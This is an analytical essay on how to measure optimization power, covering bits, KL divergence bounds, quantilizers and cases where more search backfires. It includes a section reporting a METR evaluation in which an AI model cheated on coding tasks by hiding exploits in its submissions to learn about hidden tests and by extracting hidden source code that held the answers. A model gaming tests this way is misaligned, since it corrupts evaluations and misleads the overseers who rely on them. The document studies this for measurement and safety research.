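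Tasks with equal scores can differ in difficulty. A commenter named Toby compares two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. In one, no two neighbouring bits may be the same. Only two strings qualify, the one that starts 0101 and the one that starts 1010, so the task scores 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the output must be a music file that sounds like a nice song. Many more strings qualify, so it scores fewer bits, but writing a good song is plainly harder than alternating zeros and ones. Toby also mentions the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. If the encoded route were as long as the alternating string and only two versions of it were acceptable, the two tasks would have the same score, even though producing the alternating string takes a few lines of code and finding the route could be beyond the best computers available.

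Yudkowsky replies that the alternating string seems easy because people notice no effort in spotting the short program that produces it. It would be the harder of the two for a searcher that tried strings at random and learned only whether each one passed. A commenter objects that this changes the problem. If the tester instead reports how close each attempt came and the searcher can learn from the reports, the alternating string is again far easier.

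Both of them have a point. Bits are a common unit for all targets, but equal bits take equal effort only for a random searcher. Yudkowsky writes that some spaces are easier to search than others, and that no space has an absolute easiness except under random selection, which he takes as his base case. A random searcher can switch targets without losing any efficiency, whereas a chess program can't use its skill to write songs.

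Equal bits don't imply equal effects either. Another commenter describes an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. A fair coin fails to land heads about half the time, so the AI can exert about 1 bit at most. It still scores no more than that if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures the star's energy, to power its search for evidence that the coin still exists. A person who turns the coin tails up and leaves it there scores the same 1 bit. On some other ordering, such as how much of the star's light the outcome captures, the AI would score an enormous number of bits. But that ordering is a different target, and on the view under discussion, the figure should change when the target does.

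The defender can fairly answer that common units often don't measure consequences. *Domain-limited optimization* compares optimization with energy, which is safe inside a wire and could do damage outside it. A figure in joules doesn't distinguish these cases, and this isn't considered a flaw in the unit. But energy has an advantage that bits lack. Engineers can convert electrical energy into heat or motion and track the total, which is a large part of the reason for treating all of it as one quantity. There is no similar way to convert an AI's success with a coin into success at chess.

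This defence needs a stronger claim about raw bits than Yudkowsky makes. When a reader asked what separates intelligence from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals, he answered that he does not equate intelligence with some number of bits of raw optimization power in an arbitrary domain. He defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which also depends on resources and a range of tasks. Another reader pointed out that a village idiot who is told the password to an enormous abandoned bank account can then bring about more unlikely outcomes than Einstein without becoming any cleverer. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky allows that he may have to settle for a partial ordering of intelligences, in which some pairs have no ranking.

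The obvious way to combine scores from many tasks into a single number is to average them, which requires choosing weights. Suppose one system scores 10 bits at chess and 2 at chemistry, and another scores 4 and 6. With equal weights, the first has the higher average, 6 to 5. If chemistry counts three times as heavily, the second does, 5.5 to 4. Giving every possible problem equal weight doesn't avoid the choice, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that no search method then beats any other. One commenter proposes weighting simple problems more heavily. That may be sensible, but it is a judgment about which goals matter, and a different judgment can reverse the ranking.

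### Relative but objective

Optimization power is relative, but like speed, it isn't a matter of opinion. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train moving at 30, her speed is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground, and anyone can check both figures. She has no speed except relative to some reference frame, which is what physicists call the thing motion is measured against. For optimization power, the frame consists of a target ordering and a baseline.

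In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about agency, which they describe as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They argue that whether a system has agency depends on where we draw its boundary, which variables we treat as causes, and what we count as a meaningful goal and as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the description of a system whose goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees, so its behaviour can't settle whether it has a goal. They offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later work.

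*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The case of the passenger shows that this doesn't follow. Her speed depends on the frame, but once someone has named the frame, her speed doesn't depend on anyone's perspective. The objection would be stronger if the frame were hidden or disputed, as it often is when an observer has to guess a system's target.

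If anything, the comparison with velocity makes the across-target claim look stronger than it is. If the train is moving at 30 metres per second, adding 30 converts any forward speed inside it into a speed over the ground, at least at everyday speeds. No such rule converts bits on one target into bits on another. In the eight-outcome example, the outcome worth 3 bits on the proxy is worth 0 on true value, and the outcome worth 2 bits on the proxy is worth 3 on true value. To convert a score, one has to find out which outcome it belongs to and rank that outcome on the other target.

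### One model under two scoring rules

A recent evaluation shows how much a real measurement can depend on its scoring rule. In June 2026, METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). METR wanted to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

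The model often passed in ways the tasks did not allow. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task rules out. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually marks such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

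The 11.3 and the 270 come from the same attempts by the same model, so the difference comes entirely from the scoring rule. Asking how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete without specifying whether an exploit counts as completion leaves out a choice that changes the answer more than twentyfold. Holders of the target-relative view would expect this. Defenders of the reply can accept it too, because each rule, once chosen, gives one number.

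The case shows less than it might seem to, however. A time horizon is measured in human working time, not in bits or draws. Both rules are METR's ways of judging the attempts, and METR did not establish that the model was selecting by either. METR notes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the target may shift from task to task. Every attempt that passes under the strict rule also passes under the lenient one, so the lenient figure could hardly have come out lower. The two rules therefore don't conflict as the proxy and true value do in the eight-outcome example.

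The size of the gap is also uncertain. METR considers none of the figures robust, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. Even the 11.3-hour estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.

Comparing two systems would test the across-target claim better, because it would show whether the scoring rule changes which system ranks higher. On the strict rule, Transformer puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. Sol's lenient figure is much higher, but a fair comparison would also count the Claude models' cheating as success. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software setup, so switching to the lenient rule could well help Sol more than its rivals. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol's software and research abilities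 were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

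## A third view that measures selection without naming a target

Both views above require a target to measure optimization power. A third view instead measures how far a process moves outcomes from the baseline, in any direction, and treats that distance as the amount of selection. This avoids having to guess what the process is optimizing for or decide whether an exploit counts as finishing a task, but choosing a baseline is still a problem.

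OpenAI takes this approach when it writes that the KL divergence "measures how much optimization we have done". If Q is the baseline and P is the distribution of results, then

KL(P‖Q) = the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x))

This formula doesn't use a ranking of the outcomes. With eight equally likely outcomes, a process that always returns the best one has the same KL divergence as a process that always returns the worst one, which is ln 8, or 2.08 nats (3 bits).

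KL divergence compares whole distributions, so a lucky result does not raise it. A single random draw averages 1.44 bits on Yudkowsky's measure when the score is continuous, but its KL divergence is 0 because its results follow the baseline exactly. The KL divergence for 30 flips of a fair coin is also 0, whatever pattern they produce, with no need for Yudkowsky's rule about description length. If a coin always lands heads, the divergence from a fair-coin baseline is 30 bits over 30 flips, but this implies only that something has selected heads, not that the coin has a goal.

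### Why every proxy gives the same figure

If no two draws tie, the KL divergence of best-of-n depends only on n. This follows from comparing the density of the best-of-n quantile U, nuⁿ⁻¹, with the baseline density, which is 1 everywhere.

1. At quantile u, best-of-n is nuⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as the baseline to return a result. The logarithm of this ratio is ln n + (n − 1) ln u.
2. Averaging over the results of best-of-n gives ln n + (n − 1) × (the mean of ln U).
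3. U is the largest of n independent uniform numbers, so −ln U is the smallest of their n negative logarithms. Each negative logarithm follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the smallest of n such numbers has mean 1/n. The mean of ln U is therefore −1/n.
4. The KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, also proves the formula, using exponential distributions, and points out that many earlier papers had assumed it was exact when it is often only an upper bound. Passing two distributions through the same function cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Some of the divergence can be lost if the function maps many quantiles to one outcome, as it does for a finite list. In the eight-outcome example, best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.68 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. The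 formula also grows without limit as n rises, but the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over eight outcomes cannot exceed 2.08 nats.

The score itself has dropped out of the calculation. Four draws therefore buy the same KL divergence whether the searcher keeps the answer with the highest proxy score, the highest true value or the lowest true value:

| Search | KL divergence (nats) | Mean true value |
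|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 0 | 3.50 |
| Best-of-4 on the proxy | 0.62 | 3.55 |
| Best-of-4 on true value | 0.62 | 5.86 |
| Worst-of-4 on true value | 0.62 | 1.14 |

This number allows comparisons between searches with unrelated targets, as the across-target claim requires. It also agrees with the reply on best-of-n searches, because it rises with every extra draw. But it is the same for a search that serves the designer well and one that does as much damage as four draws can do.

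### How far true value can move

A number that ignores the evaluation ordering can still limit what happens to it. The limit requires an assumption about true value under the baseline, which is that extreme values are rare. A quantity V is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ if, for every number λ, the baseline mean of e raised to the power λ(V − mean of V) is at most e raised to the power λ²σ²/2. Roughly, its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If this holds, no process with a given KL divergence can shift the mean of V by more than

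σ × √(2 × KL)

The derivation starts from an inequality that holds for any function g of the outcomes:

mean of g under P ≤ KL(P‖Q) + ln(mean of eᵍ under Q)

This is true because the gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from P to the distribution obtained by reweighting the baseline in proportion to eᵍ, and KL divergence is never negative. Now let g be λ(V − baseline mean of V), with λ positive. The left side becomes λ times the shift in the mean, and the last term is at most λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ shows that the shift is at most KL/λ + λσ²/2 for every positive λ. This limit is smallest when λ = √(2 × KL)/σ, which gives the bound. A negative λ gives the same limit on how far the mean can fall.

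In the eight-outcome example, true value is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 7. The total from three fair coins that score 4, 2 and 1 for heads has the same distribution, and a sum of independent coin flips is sub-Gaussian with σ equal to its standard deviation, here 2.29. A search that moves 0.62 nats can therefore shift mean true value by at most 2.56, from 3.50 to between 0.94 and 6.06. Selecting for true value comes close to the upper limit, and selecting against it comes close to the lower. The proxy search used the same 0.62 nats but moved the mean by 0.05. At 10 nats, the limit is about 4.5σ in either direction.

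Mroueh emphasizes that a better algorithm cannot exceed this bound, because the bound depends only on the KL divergence and the tails under the baseline. The dependence on tails also makes the bound hard to use. A designer can estimate the proxy's tails by scoring a large sample, but true value is hard to check, so its σ may be little better than a guess. If the tails are heavy enough, no σ exists, and a very small KL divergence can accompany a very large change in the mean.

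### Quantilizers and the cost of rare disasters

KL divergence is an average, so it can also be small when the probability of something rare changes greatly. Suppose a baseline trading program causes a market crash in one of every million trades, and a new version causes one in every hundred. If nothing else changes, the new version's KL divergence from the baseline is only 0.08 nats, less than half that of best-of-2. Keeping crashes rare requires limiting how much more likely any single action becomes, which a limit on an average doesn't do.

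Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent with this kind of limit. Her *quantilizer* ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the baseline. The baseline might be the actions a person would take, weighted by how likely each one is. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), she wanted an alternative to agents that maximize, such as a program that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Here the quantilizer can rank actions by the proxy score.

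The guarantee takes two lines to prove. A quantilizer multiplies the baseline probability of each action in the top fraction by 1/q and gives every other action zero, so

P(a) ≤ Q(a)/q for every action a

Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under P ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under Q

If an action straddles the edge of the top fraction, the quantilizer gives it a smaller share, and the inequality still holds. It holds even if nobody knows the cost function. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is at most 100 times as likely as the baseline to crash the market, so a baseline chance of one in a million becomes at most one in ten thousand, even if the proxy rewards crashes.

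An outcome's probability can reach the 1/q cap, which applies equally to good and bad outcomes. In the eight-outcome example, a quantilizer with q = 1/4 returns the answers that score 7 and 8 with equal probability. One is the worthless fabrication and the other is the most valuable answer. The probability of each rises from 12.5% to 50%, the full factor of four, and mean true value stays at 3.50. Like the square-root bound, the 1/q bound limits the size of a change but can't be used to predict whether the designer will like it.

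Best-of-n obeys a similar cap. Its density nuⁿ⁻¹ is never more than n times the baseline's, so it multiplies any non-negative expected cost by at most n. Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 therefore carry the same guarantee, but the quantilizer has a higher mean quantile, 0.995 against 0.990. As *When to use quantilization* explains, Taylor proved that quantilizing obtains the most utility possible for a given cap on the probability ratio. The best strategy under such a cap is to give the top action as much probability as the cap allows, then do the same for the next action, and so on until the probability runs out, which is how a quantilizer assigns probability.

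The guarantee's value depends on the baseline. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If everyday actions do a great deal of harm that is offset by an equal amount of good, a bound of ten times the baseline harm allows much more harm without ensuring that the good will grow to match.

They also do poorly when the agent acts repeatedly. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 that makes two independent decisions can multiply the expected harm from the pair by up to 64, while one that treats the pair as a single decision can multiply it by at most 8. The problem grows with the number of decisions. For example, suppose a program buys or sells one share every minute, with a baseline of even odds, and another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and runs the record as software after a million trades. Each trade at most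 doubles the probability of its baseline action, but together the trades can spell out any program of that length, including a dangerous AI. KL divergence over the whole sequence does reflect this, since fixing a million even choices takes a million bits.

### Pointless disturbance

The most obvious objection to the third view is that it counts changes that achieve nothing. Suppose half of a chatbot's baseline answers open with a greeting. A version whose answers always do has moved ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the baseline without becoming more helpful. Twenty unrelated habits of this kind would add up to 13.9 nats, well above the 10 that OpenAI reached with reinforcement learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, similarly note that some changes to a trained model raise its KL divergence without changing the proxy score or the true score.

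Scott Garrabrant has proposed a hybrid measure that deals with this. It starts from a target-neutral measure of *disturbance*, such as KL divergence, and credits an optimizer with the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility. Any disturbance beyond that minimum was wasted.

For example, suppose that four of the eight answers are acceptable and the designer doesn't care which of the four turns up. A program that always gives the same acceptable answer has moved 3 bits from the baseline. Choosing at random among the four would be just as good and would take 1 bit. Garrabrant's idea credits the program with 1 bit, and the other 2 bits are wasted motion. In general, for a baseline Q and results P, the published formula is

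credit = the smallest KL(Q‖P′), over every distribution P′ with expected utility at least as high as P's

If P is worse than the baseline Q, the credit is zero because the baseline already does at least as well as P. A penalty then applies, equal to the smallest KL(P‖P′) over every P′ with expected utility at least as high as Q's. This is the least disturbance to P that would make it at least as good as the baseline. The score is the credit minus the penalty, and one of the two is always zero. In the eight-outcome example, best-of-16 selection on the proxy has a score of −0.34 nats when the utility function is true value and 2.49 nats when it is the proxy score.

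The penalty suits accidental damage because it measures how hard the damage would be to undo. For a process that aims to make things worse, the natural measure is instead the smallest disturbance that would produce an outcome at least as bad.

The published formula puts the baseline first, as KL(Q‖P′), but the figure for best-of-n puts the results first, as KL(P‖Q). The order matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. The results-first order averages over what the process produces, while the baseline-first order averages over what would have happened otherwise, so it gives heavy weight to outcomes that the process has nearly eliminated. For best-of-n without ties, Mroueh gives the baseline-first figure as n − 1 − ln n. This is 12.2 nats for 16 draws and about 59,988 nats for 60,000 draws, compared with 1.8 and 10 nats in the results-first order.

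The order of the distributions changes how much of the divergence counts as waste. In the eight-outcome example, best-of-16 has a reversed KL divergence of 10.0 nats. The lowest-scoring answer contributes 3.9 of them, although the search returns it about once in 281 trillion runs. With the proxy as the utility function, the published formula counts 2.5 of the 10.0 nats as useful and the other three-quarters as waste. With the results first, the divergence is 1.68 nats, and the smallest divergence that reaches the same mean proxy score is less than a thousandth of a nat lower, so almost none of it counts as waste.

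The published order also gives an infinite score to a process that always returns the single best outcome, because KL(Q‖P) is infinite whenever P rules out something the baseline allows. Putting the results first, as KL(P‖Q), gives such a process 3 bits in the eight-outcome case, the same as Yudkowsky's measure. The example of the four acceptable answers used that order for this reason. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, who sketched a relative entropy built from Yudkowsky's bits, suggested considering both orders. Garrabrant's idea doesn't depend on the order, and any reasonable measure of disturbance could replace KL divergence.

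The hybrid meets most of the formal requirements that people have set for a measure of optimization, but it requires naming a target. That target must be a full utility function, which is more than the ordering Yudkowsky's measure needs, and the same search gets a different score under each utility function.

A better defense of plain KL divergence is that a disturbance that is pointless under one ordering may matter a great deal under another. The AI that builds a Dyson sphere for the sake of a coin flip scores about 1 bit on its own target, but its KL divergence, measured over everything that happens in the solar system, is enormous. The KL divergence is more useful to anyone worried about side effects, because subtracting the sphere as wasted motion would remove the effect they care about.

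That answer holds only if an outcome includes the whole solar system. If the observer records only which way the coin lands, the AI's KL divergence falls back to 1 bit, because describing outcomes more coarsely can lower the divergence but never raise it. The third view doesn't require anyone to name a target, but someone still has to decide which differences between outcomes to record, and they will usually record the ones they think could matter.

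### Equal nats with unequal effects

Gao and colleagues' second objection is that KL divergence should not be used to compare amounts of optimization across methods. OpenAI concedes that "not all nats are equal". Best-of-n stays close to the model it samples from, and doubling the number of draws never adds more than about 0.7 nats. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the model that the previous step produced. Without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so twice the training gives about four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the true score and to start damaging it.

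This is a serious problem for anyone who wants KL divergence to measure achievement. A reader of *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, the online post about the paper, asked why the team had used KL divergence. A team member replied in the comments that they had mostly followed earlier work, and added that KL divergence puts a hard limit on how far a language model's logits (the raw scores it turns into probabilities) can change.

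Gao and colleagues still found that KL divergence gives clean trends for a fixed method, so it can track one search as it gets stronger. They suggest the proxy score as another measure of the quantity of optimization, because the search optimizes it directly. The two methods looked much more alike on that measure. The proxy score is the reply's own ordering, so using it means naming the target again.

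The two bounds still hold despite the objection, because neither assumes that equal nats have equal effects. They limit how much selection can change, but don't determine what it changes or by how much. Two methods that each use 10 nats may have very different effects on true value, but if σ is 1, neither can have moved its mean by more than about 4.5.

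## Whether the reply is a finding or true by definition

The reply measures success by the ordering that the optimizer itself searches, so we need a way to identify that ordering. If we infer it from whatever the optimizer brings about, more search leads to outcomes that rank higher in it by definition, because we chose the ordering to make that true. If we fix the ordering before looking at the results, the claim that more search leads to higher-ranked outcomes is informative, but it could turn out to be false.

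### Fitting an ordering to any behaviour

Every process that changes anything does well on some ordering. Suppose the baseline is Q and the results of the process have distribution P. Rank each outcome x by the ratio P(x)/Q(x), so that the outcomes the process favours most come first. On this ordering the results always stochastically dominate the baseline:

1. Pick any threshold t, and let S be the set of outcomes whose ratio is at least t.
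2. If t is 1 or more, P gives every outcome in S at least as much probability as Q does, so P(S) is at least Q(S).
3. If t is less than 1, P gives every outcome outside S less probability than Q does. S gets the rest, so P(S) is again at least Q(S).
4. Unless P and Q are identical, some outcomes have a ratio above 1, and P gives that set strictly more probability than Q does.

The proof applies equally to a chess champion, a landslide and a program with a bug. For best-of-n the result is sensible. Extra draws favour higher scores, so ranking outcomes by the ratio reproduces the proxy ordering. But if a programmer mistypes a sign and the program keeps the lowest-scoring of its 16 draws, the ratio ranks the lowest-scoring answers first, and on that ordering the faulty program is exactly as powerful as the working one. If we always choose the ordering this way, no search can count as missing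 its target.

In a 2012 discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, someone proposed a recipe of this kind, scoring a system against all possible goals to see which gives it the highest score. The same person immediately saw that this would tend to assign every system the goal that the laws of physics hold. A sensible baseline rules out that answer, as it did for the ranking with unbroken physics at the top, but it doesn't stop anyone from fitting some other ordering.

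Fitting one ordering to several levels of effort is harder. If a search returns A after one minute, B after two and A again after three, no ordering of A and B ranks each result above the one before. Someone could still make an ordering fit by describing the outcomes more finely, treating "A after three minutes" as a different outcome from "A after one minute" and ranking it first.

### Making the inference pay for itself

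Yudkowsky's test of description length rules out most fitted orderings. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he also explains how to apply it when nobody knows the target. An observer infers the ordering from some of the evidence, uses the ordering to infer how powerful the process is, and then uses both to predict evidence that played no part in the inference. The gain in accuracy has to more than make up for the added assumption that a mind with unknown preferences is at work. Yudkowsky calls the surplus an "epistemic profit".

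In the eight-outcome example, recording one result takes 3 bits if all outcomes are equally likely, and specifying an ordering of the outcomes takes log₂(8!), or 15.3 bits. Someone who knows that a program runs best-of-16 on that ordering can record its results in 0.58 bits each on average, which saves 2.42 bits per run. The total saved exceeds 15.3 bits by the seventh run. With best-of-2, the saving is only 0.27 bits per run, so it takes 57 runs. With a random draw, knowing the ordering saves no bits, so the total never reaches 15.3.

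Yudkowsky adds that there should be no better description that leaves out optimization. For best-of-16, "it usually returns answer 8" is a better description than the full ordering for about the first 44 runs, because naming one answer takes only 3 bits. Crediting a process with a target is most useful when its surroundings vary. A chess program faces different opponents and makes different moves, so we can't predict its moves, but we can predict that it will win.

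A reader raised a further difficulty in the comments. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance alone would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 attempts. We need to know how likely the result would be if there were an optimizer, as well as how unlikely it is under the baseline. This is why we must be able to predict something from the inferred power.

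This guard restores much of the reply's empirical content, because an observer can infer an ordering from a weak search, predict that a stronger version of the same search will do better on it, and be wrong. If the observer infers a new ordering at each level of effort, the prediction can no longer fail, because every failure counts as a success on some other ordering. The guard doesn't help the programmer who mistyped the sign. The reversed ordering predicts the faulty program's later results very well, so the program really is an optimizer for low scores.

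But evidence from weak search may not show what strong search will select. Suppose the worthless fabrication came up once in a million draws instead of once in eight. Then 1,000 runs of best-of-4 would make 4,000 draws, with only a 0.4% chance of including it. Without it, the results would fit an ordering that ranks the fabrication first and one that ranks it last equally well. Their predictions would differ only for a search strong enough to find the fabrication, which is the kind of search people worry about.

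The test also depends on the observer. Yudkowsky grants that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict a person's behaviour from the workings of the brain, without referring to preferences. One participant in the 2012 discussion called rigorously eliciting an agent's own goal one of the great unsolved problems in friendly AI theory. If so, it may not be possible to measure an unfamiliar agent's power until that problem is solved.

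### Translations that score best when they are empty

When a program contains an explicit score, that score gives the ordering, so nobody has to infer it. The gain from best-of-n can be proved, but other searches need separate evidence, and some of the clearest comes from machine translation.

A neural translation model gives every possible translation a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, one word at a time. A translation program tries to find the most probable one, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 there are more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe. Programs therefore use *beam search*. They extend a fixed number of partial translations by one word, keep the same number of the most probable results, and repeat. This number is called the beam width, and a search with a width of 1 is called greedy.

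In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) describe a search that is guaranteed to find a model's most probable translation. It starts with the score that beam search reached and abandons any partial translation that scores below the best complete one so far. This is safe because adding a word can only lower the probability. They ran the search on all 2,169 sentences of an English-to-German test set and graded the output by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

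| Search | Sentences where it missed the model's top score | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| Beam width 10 | 57.7% | 0.0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0.0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

The model rated an empty translation as the most probable one for more than half the sentences. This can happen because the probability of a translation is the product of the probabilities of its words. If a model gives a probability of 0.7 to each word of a good 20-word translation, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008. An empty translation is then more probable if the model gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping immediately. The problem was worst for long sentences, and the most probable translation was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words).

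Here the reply is entirely right. Exact search cannot do worse than beam search on the model's score, and the collapse appears only in BLEU, which neither search used. *Length normalization*, which divides a translation's score by its length, supports the same diagnosis. On the roughly half of the test set where Stahlberg and Byrne tried this, exact search scored 27.2 BLEU without the correction and 36.4 with it, about level with beam search under the same correction. Changing the target ordering removed most of the damage, with no reduction in search. (It was still slightly worse than ordinary beam search, at 37.0, so they don't consider the model fixed.)

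*Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports the same pattern for ordinary beam search, where BLEU peaks at a beam width of 10 and wider beams produce translations that are too short. The exact rates are specific to the models of that period and varied among them. The largest model that Stahlberg and Byrne tested scored an empty translation highest for 25.8% of sentences.

### Wider searches that find costlier solutions

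Beam search can also do worse by its own score when its beam is widened. In *Beam Search*, Lemons, Linares López and colleagues (2022) ran it on the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame to put them in order. The program looks for a solution with few moves. They tried every beam width from 30 to 1,000 on 100 standard puzzles and counted how often adding one to the width produced a longer solution. This happened at 30% of the widths on average, ranging from 5% to 44% depending on the puzzle. Solutions got shorter overall as the beam widened, but the effect of adding one to the width was hard to predict.

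A wider beam can miss a low-cost solution that a narrower one finds, because the search decides which partial solutions to discard by adding the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost, and the estimate can be wrong. In one example from Lemons and colleagues, a beam of width 1 keeps position B, moves on to D and finds a low-cost solution below it. A beam of width 2 keeps both B and C. C's two children look better than D, so they push D out of the beam, and the search never reaches the solution below it. Lemons and colleagues call nodes like C's children *cuckoo nodes*, after the chicks that push other birds' eggs out of the nest.

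This can't happen with best-of-n, because best-of-5 chooses from all the draws that best-of-4 would have made, plus one more. It can't happen under pooling either, but a single width-2 beam search may discard the path that a width-1 search would have followed, so it isn't the same as pooling a width-1 search with a width-2 search.

Lemons and colleagues fixed the problem by making the wider search contain the narrower one. Their variant, *monobeam*, numbers the places in the beam and fills each place using only the children of positions in that place or earlier ones. Adding a place at the end doesn't change what fills the others, so a wider beam never returns a worse solution. However, the program can no longer choose freely among all the candidates. Monobeam often found worse solutions than ordinary beam search at small widths on the standard puzzle, though the two converged as the beam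 widened. *Rectangle Search* (2023) describes the same problem with ordinary beam search and the same fix.

A defender of the reply might say that the ordering the program really used was the estimate, and that the wider beam did better by the estimate when it discarded D. But that makes the estimate the target instead of the cost of the finished solution. The reply would then be true of each discarding step but would imply nothing about the search's final result.

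The estimate and the final cost can differ enormously. In another version of the puzzle, moving a tile costs as much as the number on it. With a width of 100, beam search guided by estimated cost typically found solutions of 25,533 moves, costing 85,843 on average. A version guided by the estimated number of moves, which mostly ignored cost, found solutions of 86 moves costing 622, less than a hundredth as much. "The ordering the search uses" could therefore mean either the ranking that guides the search or the ranking of finished results, which happen to be the same for best-of-n.

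### Looking further ahead and choosing worse moves

Researchers found an older example of search backfiring in games. A chess program usually can't search to the end of the game, so it looks a fixed number of moves ahead and estimates how good each resulting position is. It then works backward with the *minimax* rule, assuming that each player will choose the best move available. Searching deeper almost always makes chess programs stronger.

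Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, analyzed a game where searching deeper doesn't improve play. The board is a grid of randomly placed 0s and 1s. One player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away, the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until a single square remains. The player who moves last wins if that square is a 1. A program playing the game evaluates a position by counting its 1s. Nau calculated how often the program would choose correctly when one move leads to a forced win and the other to a forced loss, so that a coin flip would be right half the time.

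With 15 moves left, a program that looked one move ahead chose correctly 58.8% of the time. Looking 7 moves ahead reduced this to 55.5%, and looking 13 ahead reduced it to 50.1%. Looking 14 moves ahead made the choice perfect, because the search effectively reached the end of the game. Counting 1s becomes much more accurate as the board shrinks, so worse information doesn't explain the decline. A simulation of 3,200 games at each length up to 14 moves agreed with the calculations to within 4%.

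Nau then changed how the board was filled so that strong positions tended to lead to other strong positions, as they do in chess, and the problem disappeared. In simulated games with 14 moves left, accuracy rose from 87.7% at a depth of 1 to 98.1% at a depth of 12.

Whether the program in Nau's original game failed by its own standard depends on what that standard is. The program always picks the move with the best estimate from its search. But searches of depth 1 and depth 13 produce different estimates, so a standard based on them changes with the amount of search. Winning is a fixed standard, and it is what the estimates stand in for. By that standard, more search made the program worse.

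For many years people thought this happened only in artificial games. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found it in two chess endgames, in a modified version of the African game kalah, and in the 8-puzzle, a smaller version of the 15-puzzle. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) reports that the 2010 experiments found it in 5.5% to 9.2% of the chess positions and 19.7% of the 8-puzzle positions. Deeper search still helped overall in the chess endgames. Kalah was the first real game to show the problem throughout, when players had enough moves to choose from. *Thinking Too Much* describes it as a practical problem in pathfinding, where there is no opponent.

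Zuckerman and colleagues explain how looking ahead can add errors. Suppose a program mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, in 10% of the positions it evaluates, and each position offers two moves. If both moves win, looking one move ahead gives the wrong result only when the program misjudges both, which happens 1% of the time. If both moves lose, misjudging either one makes the position look won, which happens 19% of the time. Looking ahead therefore lowers the 10% error of a direct estimate in the first case but raises it in the second. The researchers argue that every game either player could win should contain positions where looking ahead adds errors. Their own program tracks the likely error and stops searching where it grows, and it avoided the problem in games where ordinary minimax didn't.

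Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, extended the result to the family of methods behind the Go program AlphaGo. They tested UCT, which explores one new position at a time. It favours moves with good average results, gives a bonus to moves it has rarely tried, and ends by choosing the move with the best average. They invented games in which a *critical rate* sets how often a non-optimal move throws away a win. For each combination of settings, they generated 500 games and let UCT explore between 10 and 100,000 positions.

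UCT could choose well after exploring about 100 positions and worse after 10,000. When every wrong move was fatal (a critical rate of 1), more search eventually made its choices worse under every setting tested. At a critical rate of 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves to choose from and the exploration bonus was large. At 0.5, the problem almost disappeared.

Their most important result for the reply is a theorem that, in games with a critical rate of 1, UCT can get worse with more search even if it evaluates every position perfectly. This happens because UCT averages the values of positions, not because it relies on a faulty proxy. In a game with two moves per turn, the share of winning positions far down the tree settles at two-thirds on the levels where it is the player's turn and one-third on the others, whether the player's first move was the winning one or the losing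 one. If UCT spreads its search evenly, the averages for the two moves converge, and it can no longer distinguish the winning move from the losing one.

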